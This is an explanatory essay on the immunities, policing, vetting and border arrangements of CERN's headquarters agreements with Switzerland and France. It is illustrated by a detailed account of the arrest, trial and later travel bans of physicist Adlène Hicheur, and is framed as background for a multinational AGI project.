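# How host states police, monitor and vet the staff of international laboratories, and what this means for a multinational AGI project

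## How immunity works at an international laboratory: CERN's agreements with Switzerland and France

An international laboratory is a research centre that several states set up by treaty and fund jointly. The best known is CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, which twelve European states founded in 1953 to study particle physics. Its site is on both sides of the Swiss-French border, near Geneva. Another such laboratory is ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in the south of France.

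An international laboratory answers to all its member states. The country where it has its seat or site is its host state, which keeps its own police, courts and intelligence services there. If the host state could use these freely against the laboratory's staff, it would have power over the work that no other member has. The organisation and the host state therefore sign a headquarters agreement, a treaty that sets out the organisation's privileges and immunities and both sides' duties to cooperate.

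Since the early 1950s, cases of alleged spying, terrorism and disloyalty have raised the question of how far such a treaty protects the laboratory's staff. The question now also matters for proposals that several states jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. These proposals are often modelled on CERN.

A host state can do four different things to a person at an international laboratory. It can vet them by checking police and intelligence files before they get a job or an access badge. It can intercept their communications. It can exclude them by refusing a visa or expelling them. And it can arrest and prosecute them. Legal immunity is a defence against courts, so it directly affects only arrest and prosecution, and even there it covers less than people tend to assume. Other clauses determine whether a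 host state may vet, intercept or exclude, and sometimes the treaty has no such clause.

### Where CERN's immunities come from

Under Article IX of CERN's founding treaty, the organisation and its staff get "such privileges and immunities if any" as CERN and each member state agree to be necessary for CERN's functions (text reproduced in LawReader's *Verdrag tot oprichting van een Europese Organisatie voor kernphysisch onderzoek*). These privileges and immunities therefore depend on CERN's separate agreements with each state.

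Switzerland was the first to sign an agreement with CERN, on 11 June 1955 (Conseil fédéral suisse, 1955). France followed in September 1965, when CERN needed 40 hectares on the French side for new equipment. It revised its agreement in June 1972, when CERN was about to build a much larger accelerator under French soil. In *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères*, Senator Pierre-Christian Taittinger (1972) told the French Senate that the earlier text had given CERN legal status only on the land it leased, and that the new one gave it legal status throughout France.

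Most other member states rely on a common protocol of 2004. The Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the *Protocol on the privileges and immunities* (2004) lists 22 parties, and neither Switzerland nor France is among them. The protocol's preamble, which the UK government has published in English, refers to the 1965 agreement and its revision for CERN's position in France. So the two countries whose police could act on CERN's site each have their own rules, and a person's protection changes slightly when they cross between the Swiss and French parts of the site.

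CERN has said that its immunity from national courts protects its independence from individual member states, and that staff with a claim against it can still go to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization. Under Article 9 of Switzerland's *Host State Ordinance* (2007), privileges and immunities exist so that the institution can do its work, and individuals hold them in the institution's interest. A CERN official's immunity therefore comes with the post, and the organisation can take it away.

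### Functional and diplomatic immunity

Functional immunity protects a person from a country's courts only for acts done as part of the job. Diplomats have diplomatic immunity, which also covers private acts and bars arrest.

Article 14 of the 1955 agreement covers the representatives whom member states send to CERN's meetings. While they carry out their functions, the Swiss police may not arrest or detain them or seize their personal baggage, and no Swiss court may try them for what they do, say or write in that role. Article 16 covers CERN's own officials (the people it employs) and its experts. They also have immunity from jurisdiction for what they do, say or write in their official functions, but Article 16 does not mention arrest.

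A physicist employed by CERN who publishes a result that embarrasses a Swiss ministry is thus immune from the Swiss courts for doing so. The article does not protect the same physicist for driving drunk through Geneva or planning a robbery from a home computer, because neither act is part of the job. CERN's *Privileges and immunities*, a page of answers for its staff, states that all personnel, whatever their grade, are subject to national traffic laws and must pay their speeding fines.

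Article 16, unlike Article 14, does not separately bar arrest, so the police might be able to arrest an official even for something that was clearly part of the job. But an arrest normally begins a criminal case, and a court that cannot hear the case has little ground for keeping the suspect in custody. CERN would therefore have a strong argument for release, though it would be making it after the arrest.

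Article 15 gives the Director-General and certain principal officials more protection than other CERN staff, namely the immunities of senior staff at other international organisations in Switzerland. CERN's Council, or somebody it delegates, designates the categories of officials who qualify, and the Swiss government must agree to them. The nearest comparison is the United Nations office in Geneva. The Conseil fédéral suisse's *Accord sur les privilèges et immunités de l'Organisation des Nations Unies* (1946) gives the UN's most senior officials the immunities of diplomatic envoys, while ordinary UN officials are immune only for official acts, as at CERN. The UN's experts on mission are also immune from personal arrest, whereas CERN's experts have only the weaker immunity that Article 16 gives officials.

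### Premises, papers and messages

Unlike immunity, which attaches to people, inviolability attaches to places and things, so officers of the host state may not enter the premises or seize the archives without consent. Under Article 3 of the 1955 agreement, CERN's land and buildings are inviolable, and no agent of a Swiss public authority may enter them without the express consent of the Director-General or an authorised representative. Article 4 extends inviolability to CERN's archives and to every document it owns or holds. Under Article 6, CERN's property is immune from search, confiscation and seizure wherever it is and whoever holds it, so a laptop that CERN owns is still protected in an official's home.

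The French rules on premises are narrower. Taittinger summarised Articles III and IV of the 1972 agreement as limiting inviolability to buildings, enclosed land and underground installations. This suits a site whose main machine was to run some 40 metres below ground, but it leaves out open land on the surface. The senator André Monteil (1966), in *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères*, reported that, as a condition of the 1965 version, CERN had undertaken not to let its premises serve as a refuge for anyone sought for the execution of a court decision. He also reported that France had undertaken to protect the site and keep order there.

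CERN's messages have weaker protection. Article 11 of the Swiss agreement forbids any censorship of CERN's duly authenticated official communications, whatever channel carries them. Censorship means stopping or cutting a message, or at least opening it to decide whether it may pass, so a service that copies an email in transit and lets it continue has not obviously censored it. CERN could argue that the copied email is one of its documents and so inviolable under Article 4. That seems the better argument, but the agreement does not expressly ban interception. The French agreement is a little stronger on paper, since its Article VII makes official correspondence inviolable. Neither provision covers private calls and messages, even when an official sends them and they are about work. National interception law governs what the two countries' services may do with them.

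### Entry and the staff list

The Swiss agreement is most generous in limiting Switzerland's power to keep people out. Article 12 requires Switzerland to make it easy for people who come to CERN in an official capacity to enter, stay and leave. They include member states' representatives, whatever Switzerland's relations with their governments, as well as CERN's staff and anyone of any nationality whom CERN invites. Measures of the federal police for foreigners that restrict entry or control the conditions of stay do not apply to them. At a laboratory that hires across political divides, this may matter more in daily life than immunity from the courts.

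No article in the Swiss agreement gives the government a right to approve or reject CERN's ordinary recruits, but Article 19 gives it the means to look them up. CERN regularly sends the Swiss foreign ministry a list of its officials and their family members, with each person's date of birth, nationality, Swiss address and category or class of post. The ministry issues each official an identity card with a photograph, which they can show to any federal, cantonal or communal authority. These arrangements are meant to let a police officer who stops someone find out whether that person has a special status. But a name, birth date and nationality are also enough to search police files, and nothing in Article 19 restricts what the ministry may do with the list. Other laboratories have stricter arrangements, such as ITER, where French authorities check people before they may work on the site.

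### Waiver and the security clause

Two provisions let the host state past the protections, one with the organisation's agreement and one, arguably, without it.

Under Article 22 of the 1955 agreement with Switzerland, the Director-General has both the right and the duty to waive an official's immunity, allowing a case to go ahead, on judging that the immunity prevents the normal course of justice and that waiving it would not harm CERN's interests. The Council decides whether to waive the Director-General's own immunity. The duty carries some weight, but the judgement is made within CERN, and a Director-General who honestly believes that a prosecution is a pretext for getting at the laboratory's work has good grounds to refuse. However, Article 23 requires CERN and the Swiss authorities to cooperate at all times to ease the administration of justice, secure respect for police regulations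 and prevent abuse of the immunities. The equivalent French provision is Article XV of the 1972 agreement. As Taittinger described it, the article ties the immunities to CERN's interest and sets out when an immunity may be lifted and when inviolability may be suspended. The Swiss rule on waiver does not provide for suspending inviolability.

The security clause preserves the host state's right to act for its own national security. Under Article 26 of the Swiss agreement, nothing in the agreement affects the government's right to take all useful precautions in the interest of Swiss security. If the government considers it necessary to use this right, it must contact CERN as quickly as circumstances allow so that the two can agree on measures to protect CERN's interests. CERN must cooperate with the Swiss authorities to keep its activities from harming the country's security. According to Taittinger,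 Article XXII of the French agreement preserves the French government's right to take useful measures for the security of France and gives CERN the same duty to cooperate. His account mentions no duty for the government to consult CERN.

Read literally, "nothing in the agreement" includes the articles on premises and on immunity from the courts, so a government in a hurry could claim a right to enter CERN's buildings or detain its staff. That reading is open to doubt, because it would make the immunities worthless when an official most needs them, and because "precautions" is an odd word for a criminal trial. The word fits quieter measures much better, such as surveillance, checking the staff list against intelligence files, or refusing entry to a particular person despite Article 12. The Swiss government's view is also not final, because Article 28 lets either side take a dispute over the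 agreement to a tribunal of three arbitrators, with no exception for security. However, the arbitrators would need at least months, and the measure would already have had its effect by then.

The clauses have also served more routine purposes. The preamble to the 2010 safety agreement between CERN and the two host states cites Article 26 and Article XXII in particular.

### Who decides whether a person is immune

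A 1964 Geneva case gives a rare view of how this immunity works in practice. The wife of a senior CERN official, separated from her husband, owed a lawyer money for her matrimonial proceedings. In 1963 the debt collection office sent her a summons to pay, which she at first contested. Part of the debt was later settled. When the office tried to enforce the rest in November 1964, it faced a claim of diplomatic immunity, so it annulled the summons and stopped the proceedings. The lawyer appealed.

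The Cantonal Supervisory Authority of Geneva decided the *CERN Senior Official Immunity Case* on 11 December 1964. The federal justice and police department had certified that the husband was entitled to immunity from jurisdiction under CERN's headquarters agreement, and the authority held that this immunity extended to his wife even though the couple lived apart. It also held that a waiver of immunity in the matrimonial case covered debt proceedings arising directly from that case, so the summons was valid. But it suspended enforcement until CERN had decided on a request for waiver.

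A federal department established the official's status, the Geneva authority determined the legal consequences of that status, and CERN had the power to decide whether the creditor could go further. The collection office was wrong to treat the bare claim of immunity as conclusive.

The case gives only limited guidance on ordinary staff. It concerned an official senior enough for immunity to cover a spouse's private debts, so only the official's rank had to be certified, and a ministry can check that against a list. For everyone under Article 16, the hard question is whether a particular act was part of the job, and the agreement does not specify who answers it first. Presumably the Director-General would state a view, a Swiss court would decide whether to accept it, and arbitrators under Article 28 could step in if CERN and Switzerland disagreed. An official in custody would have to wait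 for this process to finish.

### One site, two police forces

Since 1965 the border has run through CERN's grounds, so a suspect could in principle walk from one jurisdiction into the other. Switzerland and France dealt with this in a bilateral treaty, the *Convention entre le Conseil fédéral de la Confédération suisse et le Gouvernement* (1965). Its basic rule is that Swiss law applies on the Swiss part of the site and French law on the French part, except where CERN's own agreements provide otherwise, and each country's authorities act only on their own side.

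Annex 1 contains the exceptions for the police. If somebody commits an offence on the French part of the site and crosses to the Swiss part, French officers may, in urgent cases, follow, arrest the suspect there and seize evidence. They must then hand both over to Swiss officers, and each state gets a copy of a written record of the operation. The ordinary rules on extradition between the two countries then apply. The Swiss may hold the suspect for 48 hours while they wait for a French request for provisional arrest. The same rules apply in the other direction.

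French officers on the Swiss side remain under French law, may use their weapons only in self-defence, and must ensure that the Swiss authorities are told of the operation at once. Under Article 6 of the annex, officers take arrested people out through the gates on their own state's territory. This makes sense if it means the Swiss officers who have just received the prisoner. But the French government's explanation to Parliament, in the Sénat's *Projet de loi autorisant l'approbation de l'accord sous forme d'échange de lettres* (2018), applies the rule to the officers who carried out the intervention, which would send the prisoner out through France and make the handover largely pointless. The wording is much older than the revision Parliament was then considering, in force since October 2019, which added an article on rescue services and renumbered the rest.

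Article 9 of the annex assigns trials of French and Swiss citizens by nationality. If a French citizen commits an offence on the Swiss part of the site, French authorities prosecute and judge it under French law, and a Swiss citizen who commits an offence on the French part goes before a Swiss court. People of other nationalities, such as an Italian or Indian physicist, fall under the territorial rule. That includes many people at CERN, which has staff and visitors from all over the world.

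These arrangements make things easier for the two states without reducing CERN's rights. Under Article III of the convention, officers who intervene must respect the rights CERN has under its own agreements, so French police who cross to the Swiss part should still need the Director-General's consent. The convention also has its own security provision, Article V, which is blunter than the one in CERN's agreements. Under it, each state's civil or military authorities take whatever measures they judge necessary for that state's security, and they may consult each other and CERN "according to the circumstances".

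### Officials and visiting researchers

Most of the people at CERN are not employed by it. In September 2017, CERN (2017) counted about 3,200 employed personnel, including 750 fellows on temporary appointments, and about 13,000 associated personnel. The associated personnel are mainly scientists, engineers and technicians from other institutions who come to use CERN's machines or help build them, but they also include students, trainees and apprentices. About four in five people were therefore paid by someone else or not paid at all. Xavier Pintat's (2015) report to the French Senate, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires étrangères*, gave lower figures of some 2,600 permanent staff and about 8,000 scientists from nearly 940 institutes who used the facilities.

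Visiting researchers have a weaker and less certain legal position than CERN's officials. Article 16 of the Swiss agreement covers officials and experts. A visiting professor from Lausanne or Bologna is plainly not an official, and the agreement leaves open whether such a person counts as an expert. This matters because the *Host State Ordinance* makes the extent of a person's immunity depend on their category of staff. In France the immunities go to CERN's "personnel". CERN also uses that word for its associated members, so a visiting researcher might claim immunity for official acts on that basis. In either country, immunity would cover only what the person did for CERN, not work for their home university or their private life.

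The gap is clearer in the paperwork than in the treaties. Under a CERN memorandum last revised in May 2019, only people with a full-time CERN contract of more than three months, and their families, get the French foreign ministry's special card. Scientists who stay in France for three to six months get a temporary residence card without privileges. Citizens of the European Economic Area or Switzerland on shorter visits need only a valid travel document. Researchers from other countries need a hosting agreement, which CERN signs and the sub-prefecture in the nearby town of Gex approves, and in many cases an entry visa. The sub-prefecture returns the agreement the same day, which leaves little time for a serious background check there. A copy then goes to the French authorities, who have asked CERN to declare these scientists' professional activities.

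A host state can therefore exert control over a visiting researcher in several ways that it can't with an official, including through the researcher's visa and employer. The employer is often an ordinary university in one of the two host states, with no immunity and no Director-General whom the state must consult.

### Arresting one official in three places

Suppose the police suspect an ordinary-grade German engineer on CERN's permanent staff of a fraud unrelated to the job.

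If the engineer is at a desk on the Swiss part of the site, Swiss police need the Director-General's express consent to enter, because the building is inviolable. They do not need a waiver of immunity, since the fraud was a private act and immunity does not cover it. The Director-General is bound to cooperate with the administration of justice and would have little reason to refuse. Without consent, the police could wait outside the gate. French police cannot act on the Swiss part unless the fraud took place on the French part and the case is urgent. If it took place in Lyon, France has to ask Switzerland to extradite the engineer.

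On the French part of the site, the roles reverse. French police need consent to enter the buildings, the enclosed land and the tunnels, but not the open land outside the fences. Swiss police may follow the engineer across only if the offence took place on the Swiss part of the site and the matter is urgent, and they must hand the engineer to the French after an arrest.

Police do not need the Director-General's consent to enter an ordinary official's home. The home is not inviolable and the official has no immunity from arrest, so the local police need only the legal authorization they would need for any other resident. For most staff, the local police are French. Rachel Mazuir, who represented the department of the Ain, told the Senate committee in the debate on Pintat's report that about 60 per cent of CERN's 3,000 officials lived there, just over the border from Geneva. In 2009, French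 police arrested Adlène Hicheur, a visiting researcher at CERN, at his family's home, without involving CERN's premises.

CERN would have a say in the example if either of two facts were different. If the engineer were the Director-General, the police could not enter the home until the Council had waived the immunity. If the charge concerned something the engineer had done as part of the job, the police might still make the arrest, but a court could not try the case unless the Director-General agreed to waive immunity. In the meantime, the police could take the engineer's own computer but not a CERN laptop lying next to it.

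## The arrest and conviction of Adlène Hicheur

Adlène Hicheur is an Algerian-born particle physicist who held both French and Algerian nationality until 2016. In *Declaration explaining my absence*, Hicheur (2016) writes that he completed a doctorate in 2003 on an experiment at SLAC, an accelerator laboratory in California, then spent three years with the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory in England before taking a fixed-term post at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. EPFL still employed him when French police arrested him in October 2009.

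Aurelio Bay, the head of EPFL's particle physics laboratory, had recruited Hicheur on a four-year contract that EPFL could not renew, according to *CERN Physicist Gets 5 Years for Plotting Terror* (2012). EPFL was one of 52 institutions working on LHCb, an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider that studies how particles containing heavy "bottom" quarks decay. Brumfiel's *Physicist working at CERN arrested* reported that Hicheur was one of about 700 scientists on LHCb and probably had a minor role. CERN dated his work on LHCb to 2003, while he says he spent the years to 2006 on a different CERN experiment. Either way, CERN did not employ him. He was a visiting researcher, like most people at CERN.

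### The threat and the e-mails

In early 2008 the Élysée Palace, the French president's office, received a statement from al-Qaeda in the Islamic Maghreb (AQIM), an armed group based in Algeria. France's domestic intelligence service, then called the DCRI, became suspicious, and police began to monitor several e-mail accounts, including Hicheur's. The Local's *French CERN nuke expert jailed for terror plot* identifies his correspondent as Mustapha Debchi, whom the French authorities believed to be AQIM's representative in Algeria.

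The surveillance lasted about 18 months. In early October 2009 the agencies concluded that Hicheur had reached the "intention or desire stage" of preparing an attack, according to an Independent account summarised in Physics Today's *Arrested physicist had online contact with al-Qaida branch* (2009).

The case rested on about 35 e-mails between Hicheur and Debchi, who both wrote under pseudonyms. Debchi tried to persuade Hicheur to carry out a suicide bombing, and Hicheur declined, according to The Blaze's *CERN Scientist Sentenced to Four Years in Prison* (2012), which cites the New York Times. But Hicheur suggested "possible objectives in Europe and particularly in France" and mentioned a military base at Cran-Gevrier, near Annecy in the French Alps. When Debchi asked whether he was prepared to work in a unit that would become active in France, he replied: "The answer is of course YES".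 Court documents described in GlobalPost's *French CERN scientist jailed for plotting terror attacks* also mention military and political targets meant to "punish governments".

Shortly after the arrest, a French official, speaking anonymously, told the Guardian that the two men had discussed attacks only vaguely and had planned nothing concrete.

### Arrest and detention

Police arrested Hicheur, then 32, at his family's home in Vienne on 8 October 2009. Vienne is about 30 kilometres south of Lyon and some 120 kilometres from CERN. Police also arrested a 25-year-old brother, whom they later released. Higgins (2009) reported the next day, in *French arrest physicist suspected of al-Qaida link*, that police had searched the suspects' apartments and seized their computers. The local prosecutors passed the case to the anti-terrorist section of the Paris prosecutor's office.

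French police arrested Hicheur, a French citizen, in France, so Switzerland had no say in the arrest. Some accounts wrongly place it in another country. Physics Today's *CERN physicist remains in French jail without charge* (March 2011), a summary of a New York Times article, reported that Swiss police arrested him and handed him over to France. If they had arrested him, France would have had to ask for his extradition, and he could have argued before a Swiss court that what he had done was not a crime in Switzerland.

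Reports also disagree about whether France had charged him. RANE's *The Curious Case of Adlene Hicheur* (2009) says he was charged on 12 October 2009, while Dacey, in *Particle physicist sentenced for terror plot*, says he was in prison without charge for most of the time that followed. Both describe the same French procedure. In serious cases, an investigating judge, who is not the trial judge, gathers the evidence and can place a suspect under formal investigation (*mise en examen*) if there are serious or consistent signs of guilt. The suspect then learns the accusation and can be detained, but the investigating judge decides whether there will be a trial only at the end of the inquiry. In a 2011 written answer to a member of parliament, published by the Assemblée nationale, the French government stated that Hicheur was *mis en examen* and in pre-trial detention.

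Hicheur knew what France accused him of, but no court had ruled on whether it was true. Judges repeatedly extended his detention, including by four months at the end of January 2011. According to Physics Today's *Physicist still in French prison after two years* (2011), the investigation was due to close on 12 October 2011, exactly two years after it had formally named him as a suspect, and prosecutors would then have a month to give their view on a trial. He had spent almost 30 months in prison when the trial opened.

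### An offence that needs no attack

The accusation was *association de malfaiteurs en relation avec une entreprise terroriste*, or criminal association in relation to a terrorist enterprise. The French parliament made it a separate terrorist offence in 1996. Article 421-2-1 of the criminal code punishes anyone who takes part in a group or an understanding whose aim is to prepare a terrorist act, if at least one material fact shows the preparation.

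An attempt, by contrast, requires that the suspect has begun to carry out the crime. A person who drives to a barracks with a bomb has attempted an attack even if police stop the car at the gate. Criminal association applies much earlier. Two people are enough to form an understanding, even if they have never met, and the material fact can be as ordinary as a purchase, a journey or a payment. The attack they are preparing need not have a date or have come close to happening. The offence is meant to let police step in before anyone is in danger, but it also means that courts must judge what people intended from fairly thin evidence of what they did.

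The offence also covers people who have gone much further than writing. *Juger d'anciens djihadistes* (Jossin, 2016) describes the trial of seven men from Strasbourg for criminal association with a view to preparing acts of terrorism. Like Hicheur, they were not on trial for any attack, but the prosecution accused them of going to Syria, joining the group that became Islamic State and training there with weapons. Hicheur's lawyer, Patrick Baudouin, said that French courts had convicted hundreds of people of criminal association over three decades, and that his client appeared to be the first whose conviction rested only on internet activity.

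### The trial

The trial took place in Paris on 29 and 30 March 2012, before three judges. The timing was bad for the defence, because a week earlier police had killed Mohamed Merah, a French-Algerian who had shot seven people dead in and around Toulouse.

Hicheur did not deny writing the e-mails. He told the court that he was going through a "turbulent" time, on sick leave with a slipped disc and taking pain medication, and that the messages came from his "physical and psychological state". Police had also found Islamist militant literature after his arrest. He answered that they had left "99 percent" of his books behind and said, "Just because you read something doesn't mean you approve of it", according to SpaceWar's *French Big Bang scientist denies terror plot*. His defenders added that he had never met Debchi (reported in The Journal's *CERN scientist jailed over terrorist plot*, citing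 Le Monde) or taken a concrete step towards an attack. His brother Halim, a neuroscientist, complained that the questioning had been about ideology and whether Hicheur was a salafist or a jihadist.

The investigating magistrates argued that the e-mails went beyond political or religious debate, and that Hicheur had "knowingly agreed" with Debchi to set up a cell ready to carry out attacks.

Baudouin said there had not been the "slightest beginning of a start" to terrorist acts. That would be a good defence to attempted murder, but criminal association does not require that an attack was started. The defence's better argument was that Hicheur had never agreed to anything and was a sick man talking big to a stranger under a false name. His refusal to become a suicide bomber supports this. His "YES" counts heavily against it, because Debchi had asked about joining a unit in France and Hicheur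 had named a target there. Together the two passages don't prove that he would have attacked anyone, but they make it hard to say that he was only discussing ideas.

The prosecution asked for six years out of a maximum of ten, according to The Independent's *Ex-Cern physicist jailed for five years for terror plot*. On 4 May 2012 the court sentenced him to five years, one of them suspended, so some headlines give the sentence as four. Baudouin called the verdict "scandalous" but conceded that some of the e-mails deserved criticism, SpaceWar reported.

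Hicheur left prison on the night of 15 May, one day after the deadline for an appeal. Jean-Pierre Lees, his former supervisor, told Physics World (*Physicist convicted of terrorism leaves prison*) that Hicheur had considered appealing, but that it would have meant another eight months in prison. He had already spent 31 months there. Not appealing made the conviction final, which courts in two countries later held against him.

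### What the physicists objected to

Most of the scientists who supported Hicheur objected to his detention rather than to the evidence, which they had not seen. In November 2010 Jack Steinberger, who shared the 1988 Nobel Prize in Physics, and 18 other physicists wrote to the French Physical Society about his continued imprisonment without charge. A support committee of about 100 scientists wrote to President Nicolas Sarkozy and other French authorities. The Committee of Concerned Scientists, an American human rights group, also wrote to Sarkozy.

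Michael Dittmar, a physicist at ETH Zurich and CERN, said it was "totally unacceptable" to hold someone for two and a half years without charge while information about the reasons leaked to the press and frightened the public, probably for political ends. He would not comment on the verdict because he had not read the e-mails.

Dittmar's complaint about the detention has merit whatever one thinks of the verdict. The case rested largely on 35 e-mails, which the French state had been reading for a year and a half before the arrest, and it did not obviously need 30 months of preparation for a two-day trial. But the complaint is about French criminal procedure, which applied to Hicheur as it would have to any other resident of France. None of these physicists seems to have argued that CERN's immunity should have protected him.

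### Why none of CERN's immunities applied

Hicheur was arrested in France, so CERN's agreement with France was the relevant one. The French authorities did five things to him that an immunity might in principle have prevented.

CERN's agreement protects its official correspondence, but the e-mails French investigators read were private messages that Hicheur sent under a pseudonym to someone with no connection to the laboratory.

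They entered the house in Vienne, which was a private home and so outside the inviolability of CERN's site.

They seized computers. The reports describe the machines as the suspects' own, so CERN's immunity from seizure did not cover them.

They arrested him. Only member states' delegates and a few senior officials have protection from arrest, and Hicheur was neither.

Finally, the French authorities prosecuted him. Functional immunity was the closest available protection, but even if a visiting researcher can claim it, it covers only acts that are part of the job. Suggesting targets to AQIM was not part of Hicheur's research on the decay of bottom quarks, and he himself said he wrote the messages while on sick leave. CERN therefore had no immunity to waive, and France did not need the security clause.

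Hicheur was not a CERN employee, but this was not decisive, although people often use it to explain the case. If CERN had employed him on a permanent contract, French police could still have read the same e-mails and arrested him in the same house, and the court could still have tried him. A staff contract would have mattered only if the charge had been about his work. Police would have needed CERN's consent to arrest him in his office, but it is hard to imagine CERN refusing in a terrorism case.

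### CERN's response

CERN put out a statement the day after the arrest that did not name Hicheur. It described him as a physicist who "was not a CERN employee" and worked under a contract with an outside institute, according to Swissinfo's *Terror suspect connected to Cern project*. CERN added that his work had not brought him into contact with anything useful for terrorism, that none of its research had potential for military application and that it published all its results openly. It also said it was giving the French police the support they had asked for.

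The statement dealt more with safety than with law. The collider had been out of action since an accident in September 2008, and the news that a terrorism suspect had been working there raised the question of sabotage. A CERN spokeswoman, Renilde Vanden Broeck, said there was no sign that sabotage had caused the shutdown and that the man could have entered only the area of his own experiment, not the tunnel.

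CERN did not say what support it gave the police. Badge records and the contents of Hicheur's CERN computer account would be the obvious things for the police to request. CERN's archives are inviolable, at least on the Swiss part of the site, so the police could not have taken such records from there without CERN's consent. This was the only protection in the case with some practical effect, and it belonged to CERN, which could open its files without asking Hicheur. CERN had little reason to refuse, since it had a duty to cooperate with the host states' justice systems and an interest in showing that the laboratory had nothing to do with the plot.

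EPFL, his actual employer, learned less from the authorities. The day after the arrest, its spokesman said that EPFL had received no official notice and was still waiting for a name. Within a few days his rooms there had been sealed off, according to the catalogue summary of a press cutting, *Le physicien du Cern lié à Al-Quaida est inculpé à Paris* (2009). EPFL is a Swiss public institution without immunity, so the authorities did not need a treaty partner's consent to seal the rooms.

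Many people at CERN considered him a colleague. In late 2010 a staff club, Concerned for Humanity, placed a notice in the laboratory's bulletin inviting readers to join the support committee for "our colleague Adlène Hicheur" (CERN, 2010).

### The Swiss inquiry

Expatica reported that Switzerland's federal public prosecutor began a separate police investigation at the end of October 2009 into support for a criminal organisation. The investigation was formally against persons unknown, but a judicial source linked it to Hicheur's arrest.

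The prosecutor closed the investigation in autumn 2010 without finding evidence of wrongdoing. Dacey dates the announcement to January 2011, perhaps because the decision became public later. The French judges extended Hicheur's detention regardless.

The Swiss result is weaker evidence that the French case was empty than his supporters took it to be. The inquiry was against persons unknown and ended without a charge, which is not an acquittal. The Committee of Concerned Scientists described the result more narrowly, as clearing him of wrongdoing connected with his work at CERN, which French prosecutors had never accused him of. The French case was about private messages and targets in France, and it is not clear that the Swiss investigators had all of the e-mails.

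The comparison still suggests that the French investigators were right to treat this as a private matter with no accomplices at the laboratory, as CERN had said from the start. A person at CERN can cross between France and Switzerland during a working day, and the two countries' laws may differ in practice. Swiss law punishes people who take part in a criminal organisation or support its criminal activity, and a prosecutor might well doubt that talk about possible targets amounts to support. French law requires only an understanding and a material fact.

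### A Swiss entry ban

Switzerland still treated Hicheur as a danger after closing the criminal case. On 10 April 2013 fedpol, the federal police office, banned him from entering Switzerland and Liechtenstein for five years, to protect Swiss security. He learned of the ban on 21 May, when officers checked him as he entered Switzerland.

He appealed, and the Tribunal administratif fédéral's *Arrêt du 8 avril 2015* (2015) rejected the appeal. The published judgment does not name him, but the date of arrest and the offence match. He had asked the court to lift or shorten the ban, or at least to grant him safe-conducts to come to Switzerland for work. Fedpol had also refused to let him see his file, relying partly on the rules for the intelligence service, and the judges accepted the refusal because he had received the essential information.

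As a French citizen, Hicheur had a right to free movement under Switzerland's agreement with the European Union. Switzerland could restrict that right only if he posed a real, present and fairly serious threat, and a criminal record alone was not enough. The judges found that what he had done was grave enough to meet this test. They would not consider his complaint that the French trial had been unfair, because he had not challenged the judgment in France when he could have.

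The ban directly affects CERN, whose agreement with Switzerland is supposed to keep the border open to the people CERN invites. The judges did not mention that agreement in their published reasons. Switzerland could have relied on the security clause in response and would probably have won, but it would have had to consult CERN. CERN would also have had to raise the agreement itself, because a researcher cannot invoke it on CERN's behalf.

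### Brazil, deportation and house arrest

Hicheur's contract with EPFL ran out a few months after his arrest, and EPFL had no permanent post to offer him. In 2013 he moved to Rio de Janeiro as a visiting researcher at the Brazilian Centre for Physical Research, with recommendations from the LHCb experiment and the director of EPFL, and a year later he became a visiting professor at the city's federal university, according to The Wire's *How Top Physicist Adlène Hicheur Has Become a Pawn*. He continued to work on LHCb.

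In January 2016 the Brazilian magazine Época published a story about Hicheur's conviction. The Wire reported that journalists came to the university and knocked at his door, and he told the outlet that he had decided to leave Brazil. He was still there on 15 July, three weeks before the Rio Olympics, when federal police came to his building with a deportation order from the justice minister. He says one of the officers called it "a political decision". Three officers flew with him to Paris. He had asked to go to Algeria instead. His Brazilian visa was in his Algerian passport, and he feared that France would confine him under the state of emergency declared after the November 2015 Paris attacks.

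The Brazilian government described the measure as a summary deportation in the national interest. Vanessa Berner, a law professor at his university, called it an illegal expulsion, because Brazilian law required notice and a chance to leave voluntarily. The ministry said the police had rejected his application to extend his work permit, but according to The Wire, the labour ministry was still considering it.

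France put him under house arrest on 16 July. He could not leave the town of Vienne without a safe-conduct from the prefect, and he had to report to the police station three times every day and stay indoors from eight in the evening until six in the morning. A 1955 law on states of emergency allowed the interior minister to impose all this without a criminal charge if there were serious reasons to think him a threat.

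Hicheur challenged the order up to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which rejected his appeal in its *Ordonnance du 7 octobre 2016* (2016). The ruling calls him only "M. B." but gives his sentence, his university and his town. The interior minister had relied on the conviction and on the deportation from Brazil. The judges treated the facts behind the conviction as settled because the judgment was final. They said he had taken part in planning, preparing and financing terrorist actions, and held that only his arrest had prevented the attacks. This goes well beyond the "simple words exchanged" that Baudouin had described in 2012.

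Their reasoning on Brazil is much weaker. They held that the French authorities were entitled to infer from the deportation that Brazil had recent information against him. But the French services had asked Brazil what it knew and had received no answer by the date of the decision, almost twelve weeks after the deportation. If Brazil deported him only because of his French conviction, as he and his colleagues believed, France was using that conviction against him a second time.

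The judges also refused to let him move to Algeria while he contested the deportation. They reasoned that, as a French citizen, he could return at any moment, and that the authorities could not stop him and might not know he had returned.

### Since 2016

In December 2016 Hicheur gave up his French nationality, and France let him leave for Algeria. According to *Adlene Hicheur*, a petition that the physicist Hannes Jung started in February 2026, Hicheur later found out that France had banned him, without telling him, from the Schengen area, the European countries without checks at their common borders. France could not have done that to a citizen. Giving up his nationality thus removed the Conseil d'État's reason for keeping him in France, but also his right to return.

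He has been challenging the ban in court since 2019 and had no final decision by the time of the petition. The petition's organisers say that institutions in Taiwan, Rwanda, Costa Rica, Vietnam and Peru selected him for posts or to set up academic programmes, and that the local authorities blocked him each time, in some cases after undisclosed reports from foreign authorities. The Committee of Concerned Scientists' *Call for End to Ongoing Persecution of a Physicist* (2026), a letter to President Emmanuel Macron, makes the same allegation about Rwanda and Vietnam. Both accounts come from his supporters, and neither identifies the reports or the state that sent them. The committee calls his contact with a terrorist organisation "a serious error in judgment" but argues that the punishment has outlasted any reason for it.

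In February 2026, Hicheur was living in Algeria without an income and still working on LHCb from there. The French ban covers both the French and Swiss sides of CERN's site because Switzerland belongs to the Schengen area. However, under European visa rules, a state may admit a banned person to its own territory only if its international obligations require it to let them in. Switzerland's agreement with CERN is such an obligation, but CERN would have to invite him first.

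## What French and Swiss intelligence services may intercept

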